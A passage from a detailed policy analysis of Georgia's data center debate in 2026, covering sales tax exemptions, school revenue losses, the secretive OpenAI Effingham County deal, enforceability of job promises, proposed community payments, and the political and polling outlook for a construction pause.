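| Local sales tax on servers | $0 | $440 million |
| Total | $1.11 billion | $1.22 billion |

As a group, the counties would do slightly better without the exemption. But they would do worse if more than about 36 percent of data centers depended on it, a threshold close to the 30 percent estimate. The three counties that lost a complex would be much worse off in either case, so a county competing for its first data center has good reason to oppose repeal.

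### Property tax breaks and schools

A Georgia development authority usually grants a property tax break by taking legal title to the property and leasing it back to the company, which then makes agreed payments lower than the normal tax. In Justice and Shepherd's sample of four projects, the breaks averaged 17 percent of the tax owed, or $5.9 million a year for the typical complex. The sample is too small to show what is normal statewide, and Justice and Shepherd could not tell whether the breaks had influenced where companies built.

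McKee, who defends the industry, thinks these breaks are a mistake. He told the Journal-Constitution that data centers are "not job generators" but "real estate tax generators", so a county that waives the tax gives up the main benefit. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would stop asking for local tax breaks. A county can also lose revenue by valuing the property too low, which critics accuse Fulton County of doing.

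Schools typically receive more than half of a local property tax bill in Georgia, so they would lose roughly $3 million a year from the property tax breaks on one typical complex. They lose much more from the sales tax exemptions. In October 2026, Good Jobs First estimated that school districts would lose about $300 million this year, according to *Georgia’s building boom for data centers comes with a cost for schools* (Jacobson, 2026). The group's estimates for individual districts include $3.6 million in Newton County, $18 million in Cobb County and $35.5 million in Gwinnett County, the state's largest district.

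The $300 million figure leaves out local property tax breaks, so the full loss could be higher. But if it counts every exempt purchase, it also includes purchases by data centers that would not have come without the exemption. In that case, the loss from the 70 percent that would have come anyway is about $210 million. That amount doesn't account for the property tax that schools collect from the data centers the exemption attracted.

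A spokesperson for the Cobb County district said it had "not seen impacts on our schools from data centers". That is weak evidence against the estimate, because a district cannot easily notice revenue it never received.

Repealing the sales tax exemption would leave the property tax breaks in place. To stop those, the legislature would have to limit the authorities' power to grant them, or local officials would have to refuse them.

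### The exemption that could replace it

The computer equipment exemption would limit the effect of repealing the data center exemption for the first two years. Griffin and Dunn estimated that 82.4 percent of data centers' exempt equipment purchases would also qualify for the computer equipment exemption, so companies could still make most of these purchases tax-free until it expires at the end of 2028.

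SB 408 would have ended the data center exemption on January 1, 2027. The lower estimates of how much money it would bring in assume that 30 percent of the expected purchases would no longer happen in Georgia.

| Fiscal year | Added state revenue | Added local revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $47–67 million | $41–59 million |
| 2028 | $96–137 million | $84–119 million |
| 2029 | $346–495 million | $302–432 million |
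| 2030 | $601–859 million | $524–749 million |
| 2031 | $613–875 million | $534–764 million |

Letting the data center exemption expire on schedule could save the state little if lawmakers extend the computer equipment exemption past 2028. In that case, the November 2026 study projected, purchases under the computer equipment exemption would jump from $4.5 billion in 2031 to $28.2 billion in 2032, and its cost to the state would rise from about $178 million to more than $1.1 billion.

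The researchers suggested limiting data centers' access to the computer equipment exemption, which the chapter's demand does not mention. The legislature could therefore meet that demand by repealing the 2018 exemption and still let data centers buy most of their servers tax-free. A repeal bill could prevent this by barring data centers from both exemptions.

### Kemp's veto in 2024

HB 1192 was the only bill to advance after lawmakers spent months reviewing all of Georgia's business tax breaks, according to ABC News' *Georgia lawmakers vowed to restrain tax breaks*. During the floor debate, legislators heard that the state got back only 24 cents for each dollar it gave up.

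Georgia's *House Bill 1192* (2024) would have stopped the state from issuing new sales tax exemption certificates between July 1, 2024, and June 30, 2026. Companies that already had certificates would have kept them, and some customers with existing data center contracts could still have obtained new ones. The bill would also have raised the wage requirement for new jobs from 110 to 150 percent of the county average.

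Governor Kemp vetoed the bill, writing that it would hurt data center operators, their customers and others by "undermining the investments" they had made, and that it would hold back infrastructure and jobs. He also objected that the change was abrupt. The bill would have taken effect less than two months after the veto, and a developer that had bought land but did not yet have a certificate would have had to wait two years. Kemp's argument was much weaker for data centers already operating, because the bill did not affect their certificates.

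### The repeal bills of 2026

Lawmakers considered several ways to end or suspend the exemption in 2026:

| Bill | What it would have done | Existing certificates |
|---|---|---|
| HB 559 | End the exemption on December 31, 2026 | End with the exemption |
| SB 408 | End the exemption on January 1, 2027 | End with the exemption |
| SB 410 | End the exemption for new projects once the bill took effect | Continue |
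| SB 436 | Stop issuing certificates from July 2026 through June 2027 | Continue |

SB 410 came closest to passing. Its sponsor, Republican senator Matt Brass, had voted for the exemption in 2018 and lives near the site of Project Sail in Coweta County. He told Bloomberg Government that local opposition "probably flipped me 100% on the issue". He was a powerful backer because he chairs the Senate Rules Committee. The bill passed the Senate in March.

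The Senate wanted to use the money from ending the exemption to help pay for the income tax cut in SB 476. House leaders wanted to use it for a property tax cap. Before the session closed in early April, the two chambers agreed on smaller cuts to both taxes and paid for them partly by ending other tax breaks, including one for cigarettes made for export. The House refused to add the data center exemption to that list, and SB 410 did not pass.

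Ending the exemption would have been a poor way to pay for an immediate tax cut. Griffin and Dunn estimated that even SB 408, which covered existing data centers, would have raised no more than $67 million for the state in its first fiscal year. A bill that applied only to new data centers would probably have raised less.

The chapter supported HB 559, one of the two bills that covered everyone. None of the bills passed, so supporters will need a new one in 2027. That year, Governor-elect Bottoms plans to ask for repeal and to pause incentives by executive order (The Atlanta Focal's *Bottoms Pledges Data Center Crackdown as First Major Test* (2026)).

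### Companies that already hold certificates

The legislature could probably make certificate holders pay sales tax on future purchases. Georgia's constitution bars the state from irrevocably giving up its power to tax and voids any contract that would do so. A company would therefore struggle to argue that its certificate guaranteed the exemption through 2031. The vested rights that protect a building permit come from zoning law and would not help the company much.

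Taxing servers that companies have already bought would be much harder, because the constitution also forbids retroactive laws. A company that signed a binding order before the repeal but received the servers afterward might have a better case. A bill could avoid that dispute by exempting orders signed before a set date.

Fairness is a stronger objection than legality to ending the exemption for companies that have already built. Some chose Georgia expecting the exemption to last, and House Speaker Jon Burns said "a lot of people have made decisions based on those tax credits", according to the Georgia Recorder (2026). But these companies are the least likely to leave over a tax on replacement servers, since moving would mean abandoning an expensive building and its power connection. Ending their exemption would therefore raise more money for each project lost than ending it for newcomers.

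At least 34 data centers were using the exemption or had applied for it by 2025, and continuing to exempt them would be expensive. If one the size of Justice and Shepherd's typical complex replaced its servers in 2029, the state and local governments would give up another $135 million. To avoid a rush of applications, lawmakers would also need to set the cutoff at the date they introduced the bill.

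## Secret agreements, job promises and payments to host communities

The public first heard of OpenAI's campus in Effingham County on July 22, 2026, the day after a local development authority approved a tax break for it. Three of the chapter's guardrails, on transparency, enforceability and benefits for Georgians, would change how counties make such deals.

### How the Effingham deal took shape

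The site lies in an industrial park near the city of Rincon. The Effingham County Industrial Development Authority acquired the land in 2006. Ten years later, the authority gave two private companies, Broe Real Estate Group and the railroad operator OmniTRAX, broad power to develop nearly 2,600 acres, according to the Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham Data Center Moved Forward Without Public Input*. In early 2025, the elected county commissioners added data centers to the uses allowed in industrial zones, so OpenAI did not need a rezoning. County Manager Tim Callanan said nobody had requested the change and that the county would probably have treated a data center as heavy industry anyway.

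Georgia Power arranged the first meeting between OpenAI and the authority on October 30, 2025, according to The Current's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026), which drew on more than 150 pages of public records. Brandt Herndon, the authority's chief executive, then spoke with OpenAI by video several times a week, and officials took care to put few details in writing. OpenAI negotiated separately with Georgia Power for electricity and with Broe for the land.

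Key officials, including the school superintendent, learned of the talks in February 2026, and some county commissioners knew by March. But on April 21, Herndon told a town hall that the authority was not actively considering a data center. Representatives of OpenAI and Georgia Power met Governor Kemp on May 6. County leaders toured OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, the same month.

OpenAI released Herndon from a non-disclosure agreement on July 13, but residents still heard nothing. The authority emailed notice of its July 21 meeting to seven people and listed the item under the code name "Project Gateway". It posted a notice on its building but not on its website. Three OpenAI representatives attended the meeting, but no members of the general public did. The board approved the deal unanimously.

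The regional review of the project began the next day, too late to influence the tax break. Its final report came out on August 26, the day Georgia Power's contract with OpenAI was approved, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Georgia Power, OpenAI contract approved for Effingham center* (2026).

### The reaction

OpenAI presented the project as a model of early community engagement, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026). Nearly 1,000 people, most of them angry, came to its open house on July 23, The Current's *OpenAI data center project sparks outrage among Effingham County residents* (2026) reported. The authority later paid for a publicity campaign that texted about 25,000 phones (*Effingham agency pays tens of thousands to plug OpenAI project*). Two members of the county planning board resigned after raising concerns about what the board had known,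 according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Planning Board Resignations Raise Data Center Questions* (2026).

Opponents have filed three lawsuits. In the first, three residents argue that the county skipped a required public hearing on its data center zoning rule, The Current (2026) reported. A win for the residents might not stop the campus, since the county could hold the hearing and adopt the rule again. It could also argue, as Callanan does, that the old rules already allowed a data center.

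The second suit seeks to void key parts of the deal (Lee, 2026, *New lawsuit alleges unfair secrecy around Effingham data center*). Opponents have also asked for a ruling without a trial, alleging that the authority broke the open meetings and public records laws (*OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal*, 2026). Georgia requires a week's notice for a regular meeting but only 24 hours for a special one. The July 21 meeting was two days before the authority's usual date, so the result may depend on whether it was a regular or special meeting. The third suit, from November, alleges conspiracy and racketeering.

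On November 17 the county commissioners unanimously approved a preliminary site plan and put off a vote on a local moratorium until January. *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* (Van Brimmer, 2026) reported that OpenAI had extended a 20-foot earth bank meant to block noise after commissioners pressed it to go beyond the county's design standards. Barbara Crowder, an 89-year-old resident, told them approving the project was "a big sin". Commissioner Roger Burdette, whose district includes the site, replied that he also often hears from supporters. OpenAI still needs approval of a more detailed plan before construction, which it expects to begin in early 2027.

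### What the tax deal is worth

OpenAI will pay half the normal property tax for 15 years. The authority expects to receive about $870 million from OpenAI, so the discount is worth roughly the same amount. On August 31 the authority fixed the tax rate at 32 mills, or $32 for every $1,000 of assessed value. Georgia assesses property at 40 percent of its market value, so after the discount OpenAI will pay about 0.64 percent of the campus's market value each year. If the county cuts taxes for homeowners, OpenAI's rate will stay the same.

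The Effingham Industrial Authority agreed to give the county and the school district $30 million at first and up to $90 million over three years, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Industrial Authority Approves OpenAI Tax Relief, $90M Deal* (2026). Homeowners should benefit quickly, because the school district planned to cut its tax rate by 2 mills, which would save the owner of a $300,000 house about $240 a year before exemptions. The authority did not allow public comment at the meeting where it approved the deal.

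Officials say the schools will receive more money with the tax break than without it. Georgia gives extra grants to school districts with little taxable property per student, and the deal keeps OpenAI's campus off the county's list of taxable property. But that advantage seems to come from the authority's ownership of the site, not from the discount. In principle, the authority could have owned the site and still charged OpenAI the full amount. OpenAI might then have chosen another site, but no public body openly tested whether it would.

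### What Georgia law keeps secret

Georgia's Open Records Act lets the state's economic development department withhold records on a pending project until the company makes a binding commitment. Other exemptions cover trade secrets and appraisals of land that a public body wants to buy. Under the Open Meetings Act, boards can discuss land deals in private but must vote in public.

An NDA does not create another exemption from the Open Records Act. When Google asked Monroe County to sign one for a planned data center, the county attorney said the Act would override it, and the commissioners refused to sign, according to 41NBC's *Google’s NDA request in Monroe County sparks privacy concerns*. But an NDA stops officials from volunteering information, and residents are unlikely to request records about a project they have never heard of. Requests also produce little if officials discuss the terms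 by video and write down few of them.

Even the existence of an NDA can be secret. The mayor of Columbiana, Alabama, signed one with a data center developer without consulting the city council, according to SEJ's *An Alabama Mayor Signed an NDA With a Data Center Developer*. Orange County, Virginia, signed two NDAs and at first refused to release them, citing a state exemption for economic development records (SWVA Today).

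### The case for confidentiality

Herndon said about 75 percent of the companies the authority works with require an NDA while they choose a site. Without one, landowners may raise their prices if they learn that a rich company needs their property, and competitors can learn where it plans to expand. A company comparing several counties also wants to keep each from knowing what the others have offered. A county that refuses to sign an NDA may lose the project to another county.

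The land-price argument for secrecy is weak in Effingham because the authority already owned the site and Broe, which controlled its development, was negotiating directly with OpenAI. Secrecy did protect the deal from opposition. Burdette explained the silence by saying "We didn't want to scare them away", according to The Current's *As Effingham County data center plan advances* (2026). Because of the secrecy, residents lost the chance to object while the authority could still have asked for better terms.

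### Would a ban on NDAs have changed anything?

A ban on NDAs would probably not have been enough to prevent the secrecy in Effingham. One county commissioner said none of the commission's elected members had signed an NDA, the Effingham Herald reported. The commissioners who knew about the project kept quiet by choice. Herndon was free to speak for eight days before the vote, but the authority kept using a code name.

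A disclosure requirement would have done more. The legislature could require a public body to publish the company's name, the project's power and water needs, and any proposed tax break 60 days before it votes. Companies could still explore sites privately, but they could not get public money until the public knew who they were. The chapter's transparency guardrail could include this rule.

Counties can also force disclosure through zoning. Effingham's commissioners were due to vote on December 3 on making data centers a conditional use, which would require a public review of each future project. If that rule had existed in 2025, OpenAI could not have relied on the site's industrial zoning alone.

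Monroe County's refusal is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a statewide ban on secret agreements, because Google had already bought land there. A ban would stop Georgia counties from competing by offering secrecy, though other states still could. Few companies with a suitable site and a large power contract would leave over the loss of secrecy alone, but some still looking for a site might rule out Georgia early.

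### What makes a promise enforceable

The chapter wants "actionable penalties" in all agreements. To be enforceable, an agreement needs a measurable duty, regular reports, a penalty for failure, and a party with the right to sue. Georgia has written such terms for other industries. In its 2022 agreement with the state and a local development authority, the electric carmaker Rivian promised 7,500 jobs and $5 billion of investment, and must repay some of its incentives if it falls below 80 percent of its targets.

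OpenAI's promises in Effingham vary widely by this standard. Some are in its memorandum of understanding with the authority, while others appear only in OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026).

| Promise | Where OpenAI made it | How enforceable it is |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion of investment and 80 jobs in each of five phases, from 2028 to 2034 | Memorandum | Clear targets; the authority can try to enforce them |
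| Half the normal property tax, at a fixed rate for 15 years | Amended memorandum | Clear formula; the authority can demand payment |
| $80 million for the community over the project's life | Announcement | Clear total, but no schedule or named recipient |
| Minimal water use | Announcement | No limit in gallons |
| Priority for local contractors | Announcement | No minimum share of the work |

The Current's account of the 26-page memorandum doesn't mention a penalty for missing the job target, so it is unclear what would happen if OpenAI created 40 jobs in a phase instead of 80. The target is also lower than some public promises. OpenAI officials said permanent employment would begin at about 400 and could pass 1,000, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County* (2026). Under the memorandum, OpenAI does not have to reach 400 until the last phase.

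OpenAI raised its offer from $20 million to $80 million shortly before the vote, but the memorandum does not mention the larger sum. OpenAI says an independent firm will publish a yearly audit of its promises and that a "Georgia Community Compact" will put them in writing. The audit would reveal a broken promise but would not give anyone a remedy. The compact could provide one if it is a contract and names who can sue.

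The water promise is also hard to test. OpenAI compares its closed-loop system to a car radiator, which suggests dry cooling with little evaporation. But company officials said they could not give an exact figure for water use because the design was unfinished. A limit on water use in the local utility's contract would make the promise easier to test.

Only the authority signed the memorandum with OpenAI's affiliate, Octans GA LLC. The county has no agreement of its own with OpenAI, so it would struggle to sue over a missed job target. By contrast, Cook County's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2020) with the chemical company BASF was drafted to include the county, the city of Adel and the development authority as parties, which gives more than one public body a basis for going to court.

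Letting more parties enforce the agreement would help because a development authority has reasons not to sue. It recruited the company, and a lawsuit would publicize the deal's failure and might discourage other companies. A state law could also give the county, the school district or the attorney general the power to enforce the agreement. OpenAI should also guarantee its affiliate's obligations, because otherwise a court judgment might reach only the affiliate's assets.

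### How large a job penalty should be

The simplest job penalty would reduce a company's tax break in proportion to the jobs it failed to create. OpenAI's discount averages about $58 million a year, or $145,000 for each of the 400 promised jobs. A company that lost $145,000 a year for every missing worker would have a strong reason to hire, perhaps even for jobs it did not need. If OpenAI hired nobody, a penalty of $5,000 per job would total only $2 million a year, which it could easily treat as a cost of business.

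Both versions would satisfy the chapter's demand that data centers "face penalties". Lawmakers would also have to decide whether contractors and part-time workers count, and how long each job must last. The AI Now Institute suggests that data centers report their job numbers, local hiring, wages, tax incentives and community spending to a public state website. Residents could then check whether a promise was kept without suing for the records.

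However, less is at stake in the job target than in the property tax revenue. The campus would have one permanent job for every $50 million of investment, so it would not be a large employer for its size even if the target were perfectly enforced.

### One million dollars per megawatt

Under the chapter's minimum, OpenAI's campus would owe $3.2 billion, or about $43,000 for each of the county's 75,000 residents. That is 40 times the $80 million, or $25,000 per megawatt, that the company has offered.

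Other offers are also far below the chapter's minimum. In Pike County, Ohio, OpenAI plans to add $40 million to an existing $40 million agreement between the developer SB Energy and the community, bringing the total to $80 million, the same as in Effingham (OpenAI). The developer of the 1.4 GW campus in Saline Township, Michigan, agreed to pay about $14 million, or $10,000 per megawatt, for fire departments, farmland preservation and other local needs.

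The gap depends heavily on what counts as "community investment". If property taxes count, OpenAI's 15 years of payments would bring its total to about $300,000 per megawatt. Without the tax break, the total would be about $570,000, so the county could close much of the gap by charging the normal tax. If only separate gifts count, OpenAI has offered 2.5 percent of the minimum.

The chapter does not say who would receive the payment, which could go to the county, a city, the schools or residents. If the $3.2 billion were due every year, it would almost certainly stop the project. A single payment spread over 15 years would cost $213 million a year, or about $7.60 per megawatt-hour if the campus ran constantly at full power.

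A one-time payment equal to 16 percent of the announced cost would be less of a deterrent than that percentage suggests. The announced $20 billion is only $6.25 million per megawatt, probably too little to include most of the computers. If computers cost $30 billion per 1,000 MW, as in the earlier flexibility example, the whole campus would cost about $116 billion, and the payment would be less than 3 percent of that. Full sales tax on those computers would be about $2.2 million per megawatt, more than twice the community payment, and OpenAI would owe it again whenever it replaced them.

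The charge would be a much larger share of costs for a developer that builds an empty data center and rents it out. If the building and its electrical equipment cost $10 million per megawatt, the payment would add 10 percent, and the developer would have to recover it through higher rents. Smaller projects might go elsewhere while the richest companies kept building.

A rural county offered billions of dollars would have more reason to approve a campus despite its noise or water use, while neighboring counties would share some of the harm without receiving any of the money. That incentive works against the chapter if it wants fewer data centers. If the aim is to compensate the host community, the payment should be based on the community's costs and the disruption it puts up with, and power capacity is only a rough measure of those.

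The payment could also exceed constitutional limits. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a government that demands money for a land use permit must show that the payment relates to the project's effects and is roughly proportional to them. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the court said that fees set by a legislature are not exempt from these limits, but it did not decide how the limits apply to a fee on a whole class of projects. Georgia would have trouble showing that one campus causes $3.2 billion of local harm.

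Making the payment a condition of a tax break would be safer, because a company has no right to a tax break. But a company that gave up the tax break would owe nothing extra.

### Can Georgia require Georgian contractors?

The chapter wants data centers built by "Georgian contractors". A law that barred contractors from other states would probably violate the US Constitution. The Commerce Clause generally forbids states from favoring their own businesses over out-of-state competitors, and the Privileges and Immunities Clause protects individual workers from similar treatment. In *Hicklin v. Orbeck* (1978), the US Supreme Court struck down an Alaska law that required private oil and gas employers to prefer Alaska residents.

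Governments have more freedom to favor local workers when they spend their own money. In *White v. Massachusetts Council of Construction Employers* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a Commerce Clause challenge to a Boston rule that at least half the workers on city-funded projects be city residents. OpenAI says its campus will be entirely privately funded, so Georgia could not easily rely on that exception. An authority that owns the land might argue that it is setting terms as a landlord, but an out-of-state contractor would have good grounds to challenge that argument.

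The demand also has a practical problem. Van Brimmer reported in August that labor was already in short supply around Savannah. Five phases of construction will need thousands of electricians and other skilled workers, and a strict rule could delay the campus or draw workers away from housing and hospital projects.

The chapter does not define a Georgian contractor. If an office in the state is enough, a national builder could open one in Atlanta and bring its crew from Texas. If the company must have its headquarters in Georgia, it could still hire the same crew. A rule aimed at jobs would have to be based on where the workers live. The state could require developers to report how many construction hours Georgia residents worked and to pay for training at local technical colleges, without excluding anyone from the job. OpenAI could also set a numerical target for its promise to give local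 contractors priority.

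## Supporters, opponents and the prospects in 2027

Members of both parties backed data center bills in Georgia's 2026 legislative session, but all of the roughly 20 bills failed. In November, Democrats won the governor's office for the first time in 24 years, but Republicans kept the Senate. Some items on the chapter's list are therefore more likely to pass in 2027 than a statewide moratorium.

### Why the 2026 bills failed

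The House and the Senate each stopped the other's main proposal. The Senate passed SB 410, which would have ended the sales tax exemption for new data centers, but the House never considered the Senate's tax proposals, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats See Georgia's Failure to Curb Data Centers as an Electoral Gift* (2026). The House passed HB 1063, on contracts between utilities and large customers, but it died when Senate Republican leaders adjourned to block Chuck Hufstetler's push for stronger language.

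Hansen (2026) points out in *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* that Republicans, who controlled both chambers, blocked attempts to pause the tax incentives two years in a row. But Republicans also sponsored SB 410, HB 1063 and Hufstetler's ratepayer bill, SB 34. They disagreed about how far to go, and Governor Kemp's 2024 veto gave the House little reason to spend time on a tax bill he might also veto.

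Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones, who was running for governor, was one of the Senate leaders who adjourned. Critics accused him of favoring data centers because his family owns an interest in a development that is trying to attract them. Jones blamed the House for the failure of the tax bills and said ratepayers should not pay for data centers' power.

Hufstetler criticized Georgia Power as much as the data centers. He told Buis (2026), in *The Data Center Question*, that the utility profits more when it builds "big, expensive things". Brad Thomas, a House Republican who chaired a special committee on the use of resources, said the concern the committee heard most consistently was the effect on household bills.

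Lobbyists argued for both sides. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition said the tax bills would have "signaled that Georgia is closed for business". Georgia Power pointed to its rate freeze, and its spokesperson, Matthew Kent, said "large energy users pay more so you pay less". Mark Woodall, who lobbies for the Sierra Club, said lawmakers "had a choice, and they chose big business."

The Associated Press reported that lawmakers never seriously considered a moratorium, so the chapter's count of 20 failed bills is weak evidence of how much support a moratorium has. The count is also higher than the number of separate ideas lawmakers turned down, since at least four of the bills dealt with the same tax exemption, two with ratepayers and two with a pause.

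### Other calls for a pause

The chapter was the third prominent voice in ten weeks to call for a halt covering Georgia, after the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy on August 18 and Senator Warnock on August 28. Keisha Lance Bottoms, now the governor-elect, was already campaigning on a pause, which she called an "opportunity to reassess" (Bunch 2026, *Where they stand*).

| | What would stop | How long | What would end it |
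|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Alliance for Clean Energy | New large data centers in Georgia, Florida, Tennessee and the Carolinas | 18 months | The date |
| Senator Warnock | Data center construction in Georgia | No fixed limit | Five conditions, met one project at a time |
| Sierra Club Georgia chapter | New data center construction in Georgia | No fixed limit | All seven guardrails, in force statewide |
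| Keisha Lance Bottoms | Development and construction of new data centers in Georgia | Temporary, with no date given | A state assessment of economic and community effects |

The alliance's plan would do the most to keep projects from moving across a state line, because its five states include Georgia and all its neighbors except Alabama. But five legislatures or governors would have to act at about the same time. If only Georgia acted, the plan would become an ordinary state pause with a fixed end date.

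The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy also gives reasons that go well beyond Georgia. It argues that the AI industry needs about $2 trillion a year in new revenue to pay for its construction, and that AI companies have admitted they are not sure they can control what they are building. Georgia's regulators could use 18 months to write rules on noise, water and power costs, but they could not settle whether the industry can earn that revenue or control its technology. Under the alliance's plan, construction would resume even if both questions were still open.

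Senator Raphael Warnock's conditions overlap with the chapter's on secrecy, tax breaks and utility bills. His list also covers noise and light, which the chapter's guardrails do not, but omits clean energy and the payment of $1 million per megawatt. His office's condition that a project "will not cause air and water pollution" is stricter than anything the chapter wants. Taken literally, it would rule out any data center with a diesel generator, whereas the chapter would allow Tier 4 generators for emergencies.

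Bottoms's version is the easiest to end because the state would have to finish an assessment but not adopt any particular rule. A developer could wait for the assessment and then build on the old terms, which the chapter's conditions are meant to prevent.

### The case against a halt

Kemp has defended the industry more openly than most governors. In June, he argued that poor areas of Georgia are begging for data centers because they want the jobs (Hallas, 2026, *Kemp warns Lance Bottoms’s anti-data center approach dangerous for Georgia*). By August, he was calling Bottoms's proposal "insane" and describing AI as a contest with China that the country could not afford to lose (Bluestein, 2026, *How Brian Kemp became the champion of Georgia’s data center future*). Kemp also said of data centers that "we're not trying to force them where people don't want them".

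Data centers offer few permanent jobs, so tax revenue is a better reason than employment for a poor county to want one. A statewide halt would take the choice away from counties that had weighed the drawbacks and still wanted the project. But Effingham County is evidence against Kemp's assurance about consent, because residents there learned of OpenAI's campus only after the development authority had voted.

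On November 30, Kemp went further, telling the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's editorial board that "we'd probably be in a recession" if "this state and the United States" adopted a moratorium (Hansen, 2026, *Kemp says he's running through the tape*). His claim concerns a national halt, which Bottoms did not propose. Data center construction supports a good deal of American investment, so a sudden national stop could plausibly do serious damage. State auditors attribute roughly 0.3 percent of Georgia's jobs to data center construction, and a Georgia pause would threaten only some of those at first because projects with permits could mostly continue.

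The Georgia Chamber of Commerce makes a broader argument about competitiveness. Its president, Clark (2026), writes in *How Georgia can ensure its economic security and continue competing globally* that manufacturers, ports and hospitals all depend on data centers, and that if Georgia does not build them, the jobs that follow will go elsewhere. This argument supports having enough computing power more strongly than it supports having it in Georgia, because a factory in Dalton can use a server in another state, although some services work better with one nearby.

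Clark also cites an OpenAI report that operators in China used fake American accounts to spread complaints about data centers and electricity costs. Such campaigns are a problem, but they are poor evidence of why Georgians object. Much of the opposition is local, as the crowd at OpenAI's open house in Effingham County showed. OpenAI also has a project in Georgia that this opposition threatens.

The Chamber shares some of the chapter's goals. Clark calls for a state policy that protects ratepayers and gives communities "clear information early", along with faster investment and more power plants. The Chamber has started a program to find communities that would welcome data centers, and in September it launched a six-figure advertising campaign for the industry, according to *Bottoms, Jackson clash over data centers. Both have history with the industry* (Bluestein, 2026).

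Rick Jackson, the Republican whom Bottoms defeated, offered the most detailed plan for regulating data centers without a moratorium. A project would need local support, an analysis of its financial benefits, full payment of its utility costs, a transparency agreement and strict environmental standards. Most of these requirements resemble the chapter's guardrails. Jackson would also have let local governments reject projects. He had invested in a large data center project in Texas and presented that as useful experience.

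The free-market Georgia Public Policy Foundation also accepts that data centers create problems the state should solve, but warns against "reactionary and self-destructive policies".

Opponents could make a better economic argument about the power plants that Georgia Power is already building for data centers. If a long halt kept the data centers from opening while plant construction continued, other ratepayers could owe more, which is the harm the chapter most wants to prevent. The PSC's existing protections would limit any increase for a few years. Supporters could reduce the risk further by asking the PSC to delay plants on which the company has not yet spent much.

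### What the polls measured

The chapter links to a Science for Georgia survey to support its claim that Georgians are deeply concerned about data centers, but does not give the survey's figures, sample size or question wording. The survey's main conclusion is that Georgians want state-level safeguards, which is different from wanting construction to stop.

Science for Georgia also has a position in the debate. Its director, Amy Sharma, leads a coalition of groups responding to data centers and has written that Georgians deserve protections "before any new data centers are approved" (Sharma, 2026). An independent poll is therefore better evidence than the survey, although the survey could still be accurate.

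The Atlanta Journal-Constitution commissioned a poll from the University of Georgia, which interviewed 1,000 likely voters by telephone from October 7 to 15. Sixty-one percent opposed building more data centers in Georgia for AI, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points (Donastorg, 2026, *AJC poll*). Opponents most often mentioned the environment, nearby residents' quality of life, and water and electricity use. To count as likely voters, people had to have voted in the 2022 or 2024 general election or the 2026 primary (Sabetai and Minshew, 2026, *Georgia voters share thoughts on race for governor, US Senate and issues*). The sample therefore missed some young people and newcomers who first voted in November.

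Other polls asked different questions. The newspaper's April poll asked likely primary voters about a data center in their community. A national poll covered in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) asked separately about a moratorium and about a data center near the respondent's home.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, April 2026 | A data center in your community | Nearly 53% of Republicans and more than 75% of Democrats disapproved |
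| Georgia, October 2026 | More data centers in Georgia for AI | 61% opposed, including 47% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats |
| National, June 2026 | A moratorium on new construction | 49% supported it, 16% opposed it, 35% took no side or did not know |
| National, June 2026 | A data center near your home | 38% supported it, 34% opposed it |

The April and October polls asked different questions of different groups, so the apparent drop in Republican opposition between them is not good evidence that Republicans changed their minds. The October result for Republicans is also less precise than the overall figure. If about 400 of the 1,000 respondents were Republicans, their margin of error would be roughly 5 points, so a small majority of Republicans might have been opposed.

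People who oppose more data centers do not necessarily support a halt. Some of the 61 percent may prefer Jackson's approach, in which each community decides. But in the national poll, more people supported a moratorium than opposed a data center nearby, so some people who would accept a data center apparently want better rules first.

A Caltech survey came closer to the chapter's demand by asking about bans at the national, state and county levels. Respondents in Georgia were among the strongest supporters of a state ban, but a national survey of 2,000 people would include only about 65 Georgians, too few for a reliable state figure. About 10 percent of the whole sample supported both some kind of ban and a data center in their own county. Caltech's researchers attributed this to confusion, which is a reason to be careful with any single number on the subject. A ban also differs from a temporary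 halt with conditions for ending it.

None of the polls cited here asked Georgians whether they would support a pause that might last years, or told them how much it could reduce employment or tax revenue. According to Hansen, Project Sail, the large campus that Coweta County approved in April, will go before the county's voters. That vote may soon provide firmer evidence of public opinion on that one project.

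### After the November elections

Bottoms won after campaigning on a statewide pause, but the result was not a referendum on it. Brionté McCorkle, who directs the advocacy group Georgia Conservation Voters, told Hansen that voters' dislike of data centers reflects a larger worry about affordability, as they see technology companies and investors making fortunes while they struggle to pay their bills. That suggests many of Bottoms's voters might be satisfied with lower bills even if construction continued.

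Campaigns across the country spent hundreds of millions of dollars on television ads that featured data centers, and many of the winners promised to clamp down on the industry, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Winners in other states could help Bottoms by making Georgia's rules look less unusual to investors.

Bunch (2026) notes in *Atlanta leaders prepare for a new era of state partnership* that Republicans had held the governor's office and both chambers of the legislature for decades. From January, Bottoms will have a veto, and the Republican Senate will be able to block any bill, whichever party controls the House. Democrats will hold three of the five seats on the PSC, enough to change Georgia Power's rules without Republican votes.

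On December 6, Governor-elect Bottoms set out an agenda for legislators of both parties at a meeting in Athens, Georgia. She promised an executive order pausing tax incentives for data centers and said she would urge lawmakers to repeal the sales tax exemption. Bluestein and colleagues noticed that the speech did not mention the construction moratorium, but Bottoms's aides said she was still committed to it.

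One speech is weak evidence of a retreat, particularly since data centers were only a small part of it. Bottoms focused on healthcare, housing, schools and affordability, and called for a bipartisan expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes (Jabour, 2026, *Bottoms calls for bipartisan Georgia Medicaid expansion*). Her choice of subjects still matters, because Medicaid expansion also needs votes in the Republican Senate, and she may not want to use much of her influence there on a moratorium.

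Money is another constraint. Bottoms promised new spending while acknowledging the state's budget challenges (Wickert, 2026, *Keisha Lance Bottoms pledges ‘meaningful steps’ despite budget challenges*). Repealing the tax exemption would not solve these challenges quickly, because companies could still use the computer equipment exemption for most purchases until the end of 2028.

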